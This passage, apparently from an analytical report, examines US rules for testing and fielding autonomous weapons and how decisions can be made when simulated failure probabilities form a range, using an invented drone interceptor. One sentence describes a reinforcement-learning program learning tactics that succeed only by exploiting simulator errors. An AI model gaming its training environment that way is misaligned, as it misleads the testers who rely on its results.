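Only the 1982 range clearly missed. The sample is far too small to show that published ranges are usually too narrow, and these cases are famous partly because of their accidents. Even if each range had a 90% chance of containing the truth, there would be a 27% chance of at least one miss among three independent ranges. To show with 95% confidence that a method is right at least 90% of the time, analysts would need 29 independent ranges that all contained the truth. They would also need to know the truth in each case, which can take longer than 50 years, as with the reactors.

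Width alone is a poor guide to quality. An owner willing to lose 1 flight in 500 could have wrongly approved the Shuttle based on the 1982 range. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 spans a factor of 1,000, twice that of the range Li and colleagues called too wide to be meaningful. It would have contained both the reconstructed risk of the first flight and the final record. It would not have settled the owner's decision, but it would have given the owner a reason to look for the faults before flying.

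## What do US rules for fielding autonomous weapons ask of simulation?

Pentagon rules require testers to estimate how wrong a simulator might be and to decide in advance how much uncertainty they will accept. But the rules set no limit on an autonomous weapon's probability of failure, and they do not specify what officials should do when the lower bound on that probability is below such a limit and the upper bound is above it.

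### What the simulation manual requires

The most specific requirements are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers any simulation that replaces live data in an operational test, which examines how well a weapon works in realistic use. The agency that runs the test also accredits the simulator, and must start by writing an accreditation plan that states how much uncertainty in the simulator's results is acceptable for their intended use.

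Setting this limit early makes it harder to relax once the results are in. But a limit on the width of the range alone could mislead. Suppose the airfield interceptor's test agency required the upper bound on the failure rate to be no more than three times the lower bound. The agency would reject a range of 1 to 6 in 10,000, even though all of it is below the owner's ceiling of 1 in 1,000. It would accept a range of 8 to 12 in 10,000, which doesn't show whether the interceptor meets the ceiling. Since the manual ties acceptable uncertainty to the intended use, the agency could instead check whether the whole range lies on one side of the ceiling.

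The manual also forbids testers to validate a simulator with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. But it calls for developers to keep improving the simulator with live results, so each live trial can be used for only one of these purposes. If the interceptor's developers use 20 of the 30 live trials to correct the simulated glare, ten remain for validation. A bias of 4.5 points in the likeness scores would be enough to bring the failure probability to the ceiling, but ten trials would detect that bias only about 30% of the time, compared with 69% for all 30.

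When testers have no live data for some conditions, they can study how sensitive the simulator's results are to its inputs, compare it with a more detailed simulator, or ask experts. They can sometimes use physical laws to extrapolate from conditions they have tested, though this would help more with the interceptor's motion than with its recognition software. The Department of Defense warns that missing live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulator for those conditions, but gives no criterion for when it should.

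Validation reports have to include numerical estimates of uncertainty even when there are no live data for comparison. The manual allows Fermi estimates, which are quick calculations from educated guesses. Making them at least forces testers to consider the simulator's error, but they are a weak basis for bounding the probability of rare failures. For example, if testers guess that real scores average 4.5 points higher than simulated ones, and that guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the interceptor's failure probability could be anywhere from 5 to 40 in 10,000.

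### Two meanings of "statistical"

The manual divides uncertainty into "statistical" and "non-statistical" and requires estimates of both. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks as testers collect more samples. Non-statistical uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors, which more samples don't reduce. For the interceptor, running only 100,000 simulations causes statistical uncertainty, while unrealistic glare and the missing quadcopter cause non-statistical uncertainty.

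This division is useful, but it differs from the one between chance and ignorance, because the error that more simulation runs reduce is a form of ignorance.

In the May 2025 guidebook that accompanies the manual, the Department of Defense uses "statistical" differently. It distinguishes statistical from "knowledge" uncertainty, and notes that others call these aleatory and epistemic. The methods section states that testers can describe statistical uncertainty better with more samples but cannot reduce it, which contradicts the manual. So an official who reads that a simulator's statistical uncertainty is small cannot tell from the label whether engagements vary little or the testers ran many simulations.

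### A probability box in an official guidebook

The guidebook also illustrates a probability box built from nested simulations. Analysts then widen the box, as Roy and Oberkampf proposed, to allow for numerical error and for the gap between simulated and live results. The Department of Defense explains that a given result then has a range of probabilities and "no single value".

A test team that reported failure bounds could therefore cite official guidance in support, although the guidebook does not prescribe any method. The team's method would still be weak on rare failures, such as those that the missing quadcopter causes.

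The guidebook comes closest to a decision rule in an invented example about a missile warning system for aircraft. The system must pass each threat it detects to a second tracker in less than 500 milliseconds. The programme wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the system does this at least 99% of the time under any combination of altitude, range, speed and background clutter in the test. After 22 runs, the analysts calculate an upper confidence limit for the average time in each condition. The limit is above 500 milliseconds in two conditions, so the evidence for those two is insufficient.

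This example is cautious because it uses the unfavourable end of a range to assess the system. However, the range covers only the error from having few runs. A 99% success rate would also allow ten times as many failures as the interceptor's ceiling. The guidebook doesn't make the example a general rule, and it leaves programme managers to decide how much risk to accept.

### What the AI manual leaves out

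On the same day as the simulation manual, the Pentagon issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers weapons that use AI or act autonomously. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "gull" or "drone". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature.

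The interceptor's recognition software would probably be covered, but not a program that had learned to manoeuvre by practising against simulated drones. The omission is a problem because the program may learn tactics that work only because of an error in the simulator, and testers who use the same simulator will then see those tactics succeed. The simulation manual still applies to such a weapon, since it exempts no type of software.

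For the software it does cover, the AI manual requires a set of test data that developers never see, which prevents them from tuning the software to the test. The set has to include situations unlike those in the training data, so that testers can find out how the software performs in them. But the data may be synthetic, and if they come from a simulator that lacks the friendly quadcopter, keeping them secret will not reveal the problem.

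The Department of Defense also requires live-fire testing, which examines a weapon's lethality and its ability to survive attack. These tests must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data. Testing must continue after fielding. Programme managers must specify what would trigger new tests, and testers must watch for real conditions that differ from the software's training data. These requirements suit an estimate that can become invalid when an enemy adapts, although the manual sets no expiry date.

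### Senior reviews and limited approvals

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the directive requires senior officials to review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research and engineering for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

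The directive requires rigorous and realistic testing and aims to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as the interceptor firing at a gull. When the weapon or its surroundings change, further testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will still avoid such engagements. The passages on testing do not give a number for this confidence. If the interceptor's failure bounds were 0.23 and 1.35 in 1,000, some reviewers could approve it and others reject it, and both could argue that they had followed the directive.

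The guidebook is advisory. It recommends using simulation to complement live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. It also recommends that the government own the simulators, so that a weapon's developer does not control the evidence. Where practical, it suggests running the weapon's actual software inside the simulator. Doing so would remove one source of error for the interceptor, though the software would still receive simulated images.

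Its most useful suggestion for a weapon with a wide range may be task-based certification. Testers approve a system for the tasks it has shown it can do and add others later, much as a trainee pilot gains qualifications one at a time. Since the interceptor's simulated failures cluster at dusk, its owner could seek approval for daytime use first. The evidence would then have to cover fewer conditions, but the daytime estimate would still need an allowance for the simulator's error.

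The Department of Defense also suggests plotting failures over time and using the trend to predict when a system will be good enough. This could work for common mistakes, such as losing track of a drone, but would work badly for the interceptor's rare failures. Suppose a software update cuts the failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and testers run 30 trials of each version. There is a 72% chance that neither version fails at all, in which case the plot would show no improvement.

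### One range, several probability levels

Safety engineers classify hazards with a separate standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). An amended version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), was still current in June 2026. The 2012 text sorts hazards that have not been eliminated into five probability levels, from "frequent" to "improbable". It describes each level in words, both for the life of one item and for a whole fleet. A failure probability per engagement therefore cannot be assigned a level until someone specifies the number of engagements.

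Suppose the interceptor's failure bounds were 5 in 100,000 and 3 in 100, about as far apart as those of the structure that Li and colleagues analysed. If each interceptor goes through 100 engagements in its life, the chance of at least one failure is 0.5% at the lower bound, which fits "remote" (unlikely but possible in the life of an item). At the upper bound, each interceptor would fail three times on average, which fits "probable" (several times in the life of an item). The range also covers "occasional", the level in between.

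If each interceptor goes through only 20 engagements, the chance that it fails at least once falls to 46%, assuming the upper bound on the failure probability per engagement. This fits "occasional" better than "probable", although the failure probability per engagement is the same. Programmes can also define the levels numerically, which might sort these cases differently, but they have to document any numbers they use.

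The standard combines the probability level with the severity of the harm to give a risk level. With 100 engagements per interceptor, the two ends of the range give these results:

| Possible result of a failure | Risk at 5 in 100,000 | Risk at 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or a loss of at least $10 million | Serious | High |
| Permanent partial disability, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Medium | High |
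| An injury that costs working days, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Medium | Serious |
| A lesser injury or loss | Low | Medium |

Each hazard must have a single probability level, and the rules for choosing it do not cover ranges. An analyst could use the upper bound, the lower bound or something in between. The choice can affect whether a representative of the weapon's users must agree to the risk, which is required before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Both ends of the range require this agreement if a failure could kill someone, but only the upper end requires it if the worst result is a permanent partial disability.

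The Department of Defense assesses software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. It does not let engineers rely on probability alone, because engineers cannot tell from past data how often a particular function will fail. Software belongs in the most demanding category if it could kill or permanently disable someone and it controls dangerous hardware with no safe way for anything else to detect a fault and intervene. Engineers then have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. The interceptor's developers would have to do this work even if the simulated failure rate were low.

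This is a sensible precaution when a simulator may be wrong, but it does not replace failure bounds. Careful analysis of the code can find programming errors, but recognition software with no such errors may still mistake a quadcopter for a hostile drone.

### Who checks the simulator?

The agencies that accredit simulators work for the military services and other parts of the Pentagon that buy the weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, provides an outside check. Under the simulation manual, it approves the simulation strategy for every programme on its oversight list, reviews the validation plans, and independently analyses the results. It can also waive the rule that testers must accredit a simulator before using it for runs that count as evidence.

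The Pentagon has been cutting this office. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. The office will probably have less capacity to examine each simulator, even as demand for this work grows. The AI manual requires testing to keep pace with software development, and both manuals apply to every acquisition route, including those meant to field weapons quickly. If a drone's software changes every month, its simulator could need rechecking many times in the period a conventional weapon takes to finish its first test programme.

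The office has also removed all its public reports from its website, Terrill reported in August 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the committees that oversee the military, objected in a letter. They argued that the annual reports help ensure that the Pentagon fixes critical deficiencies before service members are hurt or killed.

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, but not to withhold all of them. The simulation manual requires officials to protect any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, which would include a full list of the conditions in which an interceptor fails. DOT&E's public reports, however, disclosed the deficiencies in the F-35's simulator and the Navy's missed live firings aboard the carrier Gerald R. Ford. Those facts would be of little use to an enemy, but they help outsiders judge how far to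 trust a simulated result.

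## How can a fielding decision be made on a range?

The width of a range affects a fielding decision only if the ceiling lies inside the range. If both bounds are sound, an owner can approve a weapon whose whole range is below the ceiling and reject one whose whole range is above it.

US fielding rules do not cover weapons whose range of possible failure rates extends both below and above the ceiling. One approach is to reject any weapon whose upper bound exceeds the ceiling. This does not account for the risk of rejection, such as leaving an airfield without an interceptor exposed to hostile drones, or for options between approval and rejection. Decision theorists have developed several rules for comparing options whose probabilities are uncertain, but these rules sometimes lead to different choices.

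### Three options for one interceptor

Suppose the owner measures benefits and harms in the same units, and one failure does 1,000 units of harm. Using the interceptor around the whole airfield brings an average benefit of 10 units per engagement, so if the failure probability is $p$, the average net benefit is $10-1000p$ units. Using it only over a fenced-off area brings a benefit of 4 units, but the range of failure probabilities is lower.

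| Option | Failure probability, per 1,000 | Value per engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0.05 to 20 | −10 to 9.95 |
| Restricted use | 0.01 to 2 | 2 to 3.99 |
| Not fielding | None | 0 |

Under these invented values, full use is worth more than not fielding as long as $p$ is below 1 in 100, which is a more lenient limit than a ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

### Ruling options out

The simplest rule, interval dominance, eliminates an option if its best value is below another option's worst value. Restricted use is worth at least 2 units and not fielding is worth 0, so the rule eliminates not fielding. It does not eliminate either full or restricted use, because their ranges overlap.

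Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley developed, eliminates an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi advocated, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Both rules also eliminate not fielding and keep full use and restricted use. If the two failure probabilities can take any combination of values, full use could be better than restricted use by 7.95 units or worse by 13.99.

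The three rules agree here, but they can disagree in other cases. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
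| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 6 shows the main weakness of interval dominance. The rule keeps bet 6 because its range overlaps with the others, even though bet 1 has a higher expected payoff at every allowed probability of heads. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that interval dominance can even keep an option that is worse than another whatever happens.

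The objection to maximality is that it keeps bet 5, which is never the best choice. Bet 2 beats it if the probability of heads is below 41%, and bet 3 beats it if that probability is above 35%. Troffaes points out that choosing bet 2 a fifth of the time and bet 3 otherwise does better than bet 5, with an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that maximality can keep options that are never best even when mixtures are available, if the credal set leaves out part of its own boundary.

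A weapon's owner is unlikely to decide by lottery, though an owner with many airfields could use different options at different sites. Without a mixture, bet 5 has the highest guaranteed expected payoff of the six bets, so a cautious owner could reasonably object to E-admissibility discarding it.

Troffaes notes that under all three rules, the list of surviving options can only get shorter as evidence shrinks the credal set.

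### Picking one option

Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), where Γ stands for the credal set, selects the option with the highest worst-case expected value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler are among its best-known advocates. Here it selects restricted use, which is worth at least 2 units, and in the coin example it selects bet 5. The main objection is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose new evidence lowered the upper failure bound for full use to 8.1 in 1,000, so that full use was worth between 1.9 and 9.95 units. Γ-maximin would still select restricted use, giving up a possible gain of about 6 units to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

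The Hurwicz rule weights the worst case by $\alpha$ and the best case by $1-\alpha$. Full use then scores $9.95-19.95\alpha$ and restricted use scores $3.99-1.99\alpha$. Full use scores higher if $\alpha$ is below about 0.33.

The evidence does not determine this weight, so two officials with weights of 0.30 and 0.35 would choose differently on the same facts. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, criticises the related midpoint rule, under which people bet as if the true probability were in the middle of its range. He argues that if evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it would be strange for it to fix an exact price for a bet. The same objection applies to any fixed weight. But officials can still use the switching point of 0.33 to see how much caution it takes to prefer restricted use.

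The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much an owner loses by not having chosen the best option. The largest regret for full use is 13.99 units, which occurs when full use is worth −10 and restricted use would have been worth 3.99. The largest regret is 7.95 for restricted use and 9.95 for not fielding the weapon, so the rule selects restricted use.

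Adding an option can change this result even if that option is not chosen. Suppose the owner could also field the interceptor at a second airfield, which would double the gains and losses of full use. The new option could be worth as much as 19.9 units, so the largest regret for restricted use rises to 17.9. The new option has a largest regret of 23.99. The largest regret for full use is still 13.99, which is now the smallest, although the gains and losses of full and restricted use have not changed.

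Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable. *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models* (Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues, 2021) applies it to failure bounds. Suppose the best guesses for the interceptor's failure probability are 1 in 1,000 for full use and 0.2 in 1,000 for restricted use, and both could be too low by a factor of up to $k$. In the worst case, full use is worth $10-k$ and restricted use $4-0.2k$.

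If the owner needs at least 1 unit, full use is acceptable up to a $k$ of 9 and restricted use up to 15, so restricted use is more robust. If the owner needs at least 3 units, the limits fall to 7 for full use and 5 for restricted use, so full use is more robust. Ajenjo and colleagues call this a reversal of preference. They acknowledge that the result may depend on the best guess and on how analysts model the uncertainty around it. For example, if the best guess for full use were 2 in 1,000, restricted use would be more robust even for an owner who needs at least 3 units.

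| Rule | Choice for the interceptor |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Full or restricted use |
| Γ-maximin | Restricted use |
| Hurwicz | Full use if the worst case weighs less than about 0.33, otherwise restricted use |
| Minimax regret | Restricted use |
| Info-gap, with the first best guesses | Not fielding if 0 units are enough, restricted use for a need of up to 2.5, full use above that |

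Maximality seems the best rule to start with, because it eliminates an option only if another option is better under every distribution still in the credal set. The choice among the remaining options depends on how cautious the owner wants to be, and the owner can use the other rules to see what different kinds of caution imply.

### Ignorance that cancels out

An owner often has to decide whether to replace an old weapon with a new one. Suppose simulations of both weapons share an error of unknown size, perhaps because they use the same model of glare. The new weapon fails $k$ times in 10,000 engagements and the old one $3k$ times, where $k$ could be anything from 1 to 50. The new weapon's failure rate is then between 1 and 50 in 10,000, and the old one's is between 3 and 150.

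These ranges overlap almost entirely, so interval dominance cannot rank the weapons. But the new weapon fails a third as often at every value of $k$. Maximality compares the weapons at each value of $k$, so it eliminates the old one if the two are otherwise equally good. For this comparison, analysts have to simulate both weapons with the same values of the unknown parameters and report the range of the difference or ratio between their failure rates, because a separate range for each weapon would hide the new one's advantage.

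*Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?* (Reichert and Borsuk, 2005) describes the same difficulty in environmental models. The uncertainty in a prediction is often much larger than the expected difference between two policies, so the choice of policy seems to have little effect.

Errors cancel only if the options share them. Suppose each weapon's failure rate could also be wrong by a separate factor. If that factor is at most 1.7 in either direction, the new weapon is still better in every case. If it could be 2, the new weapon might fail $2k$ times in 10,000 and the old one only $1.5k$ times, so the new weapon is no longer certain to be better.

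Even if the new weapon is better than the old one, it may not be good enough. With a ceiling of 10 in 10,000, the new weapon passes only if $k$ is 10 or less. The old weapon's service record can help narrow the range. If the old weapon failed 6 times in 2,000 real engagements, the 95% interval for its failure probability is about 11 to 65 in 10,000, which implies a $k$ between about 4 and 22. The new weapon's range then shrinks from 1–50 to 4–22 in 10,000 before its first live trial.

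### What is another trial worth?

A trial is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Let $u(a)$ be the value of option $a$, and let $X$ be what the owner would learn. The value of that information is

$$V_X=\mathrm{E}_X\left[\max_a \mathrm{E}[u(a)\mid X]\right]-\max_a \mathrm{E}[u(a)]$$

The first term is the average value of the best choice after learning $X$, and the second is the value of the best choice now. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) offers another measure, the probability that learning $X$ changes the best choice, which analysts can get from the same calculation with almost no extra work.

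Both measures need probabilities. Suppose the interceptor's failure probability in full use is equally likely to be 0.05 or 20 in 1,000, the two ends of its range. For simplicity, suppose restricted use is worth exactly 3 units. Full use is worth slightly less than 0 on average, so the owner should choose restricted use for now.

The owner could first run 100 live trials under the conditions of full use. There is a 56% chance that none ends in failure. If none does, the probability of the bad case would fall from 50% to 12%, and full use would be worth 7.6 units, which is 4.6 more than restricted use. The trials are therefore worth 0.56 × 4.6, or 2.6 units per later engagement. That is 2,600 units over 1,000 engagements, so the trials are worth running if each costs less than 26 units, or 2.6% of the cost of one failure.

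In this example, 30 trials would be worth nothing, because restricted use would still be slightly better even if none of them ended in failure. It takes at least 32 trials to change the decision, so an owner who considered trials one at a time, without planning a longer series, would never run the first one.

The equal odds are only an assumption, but the decision to run trials may not depend on them. Full use is the better choice now if the bad case has a probability of 10%, and restricted use is better if the probability is 50%. Between these values, 100 trials are worth between 1.1 and 3.9 units per engagement, so the owner may be sure that the trials are worthwhile while still unsure how to field the weapon.

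Some ranges are too wide for trials to narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows that if analysts start by allowing every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, they will still allow every value after updating on the evidence. Excluding only the most extreme probabilities at the start is enough to let them learn from trials. If the interceptor's analysts start with a range of 1% to 99% for the probability of the bad case, 100 trials without a failure change the range to between 0.1% and 93%, and 500 bring the upper end down to 0.4%.

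Analysts also need to decide which trial to run. A common sensitivity measure is how fast the failure probability changes with each parameter. But a parameter can affect the failure probability a lot without affecting the decision, so *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) proposes ranking parameters by the value of knowing them. For example, the failure probability in restricted use is uncertain by a factor of 200, but learning it exactly would not change the decision, because restricted use is worth at least 2 units whatever that probability is and full use is worth about 0 on average. Learning the failure probability in full use would be worth about 3.5 units. The trials should therefore take place outside the fenced-off area, unless the two uses share a fault that is easier to find inside it.

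A ranking of uncertainties by the value of resolving them should exclude chance variation. In the worked example of *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, knowing one aleatory quantity in advance would be worth 1.88 million euros, about twice the value of a perfect model. The paper omits this quantity from its table because nobody can reduce the uncertainty about it.

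An owner who has no probabilities can take one unknown at a time, fix it at several values, and check whether the ceiling still lies inside the range. If it does at every value, measuring that unknown alone will not settle the decision.

### When the rules do not rank the options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that ranges can leave a decision-maker unable to choose, as maximality does with full and restricted use. It replies that the evidence sometimes doesn't rank the options, and a good model should reflect that. Being undecided is also different from finding two options equally good. If full and restricted use were exactly tied, raising the benefit of restricted use by 0.1 units would make it the better option, but here the same increase would leave the choice undecided.

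This reply is convincing about belief but less useful to an official with a deadline. In practice, failing to decide means not fielding the interceptor, which is the only option that maximality rules out. The official could choose restricted fielding while trials continue, since it is worth at least 2 units and keeps full use available. Averaging over ignorance would rank all the options, but the ranking might depend on odds that nobody can justify.

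### Decisions made one after another

A sequence of reasonable choices can also produce a bad result. Suppose the owner can buy two upgrades. The first gains 15 units if real glare is weaker than simulated and loses 10 if it is stronger. The second loses 10 if glare is weaker and gains 15 if it is stronger. Buying both gains 5 units either way. If the probability of stronger glare is between 10% and 80%, the first upgrade alone has an expected value between −5 and 12.5, and the second between −7.5 and 10. Because both ranges include negative values, permissive rules such as E-admissibility allow the owner to refuse each upgrade in turn and miss the guaranteed 5 units.

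Elga used bets with these payoffs to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he conceded that Γ-maximin escapes the argument. An owner who follows that rule and plans ahead will see that buying the first upgrade leads to buying the second, for a guaranteed gain of 5, whereas refusing the first leads to refusing both. Chandler proves that Γ-maximin avoids the double refusal if people are certain, among other things, that they will choose rationally later. He also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both.

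Γ-maximin has a different problem with sequences, because it can require people to pay to avoid information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how this fails when probabilities are ranges. Suppose ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten in each, in unknown proportions, and a fair coin decides which urn someone draws from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. But someone who learns which urn was picked can only say that the chance of black is between 0 and 1. Under Γ-maximin they will then refuse the bet, whichever urn it is, so they should be willing to pay almost 1 beforehand not to find out.

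The same could happen with a weapon. Suppose each of two factories made half of a fleet of interceptors, and the average failure probability is 0.8 in 1,000, but nobody knows how the factories differ. An owner with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would approve an interceptor picked at random. If the owner then learned from the serial number which factory had made it, they would know only that its failure probability is between 0 and 1.6 in 1,000. Going by the upper bound, they would reject it, whichever factory it came from.

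Bradley and Steele prefer a permissive rule that keeps every option that is not dominated. They prove that this rule sometimes lets people pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to. So no rule discussed here avoids both problems completely. Owners can reduce the harm by judging related purchases together, which would reveal the certain gain from the two upgrades. In the factory example, the sensible response to the wider range is to test interceptors from each factory separately.

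### Whoever sets the widest range

Ranges also give people a reason to exaggerate uncertainty. Suppose tests show that a rival interceptor is worth exactly 1 unit. Restricted use is worth at least 2, so the rival is eliminated. If the seller withholds the test results and the owner can say only that the rival is worth between −50 and 5 units, it stays on the list under interval dominance and may also stay under maximality.

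Under Γ-maximin, withholding results would hurt the seller, but opponents of a weapon would gain by raising the upper bound on its failure rate. If one expert persuaded the owner that restricted use might fail 4.1 times in 1,000, the worst case for restricted use would be −0.1 units, and an owner following the rule would not field the weapon.

Single probabilities can also be manipulated, for example by choosing between two neutral-looking distributions, and the manipulation may be harder to notice. A range at least has two visible ends that others can challenge. The owner can require evidence for each end, fix the calculation method before the results arrive, and give the work to people with no stake in the decision. Publishing the value at which the decision would change also helps. For restricted use, that value is 4 failures in 1,000, twice the present upper bound, so an expert who wants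 to block restricted use would have to defend a failure probability above that.
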